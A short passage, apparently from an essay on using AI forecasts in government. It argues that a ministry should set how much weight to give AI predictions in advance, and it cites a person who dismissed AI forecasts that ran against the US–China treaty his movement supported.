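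The ministry should also decide how much weight to give the AI before seeing its answers, because a minister with a favourite policy could otherwise dismiss forecasts that count against it. When two AI systems gave very low chances of the US–China treaty that Alexander's own movement was working for, he decided that they were probably not good at that kind of question. He may well be right, since such a treaty is unlike most questions in forecasting contests, but he admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they really challenged his worldview.
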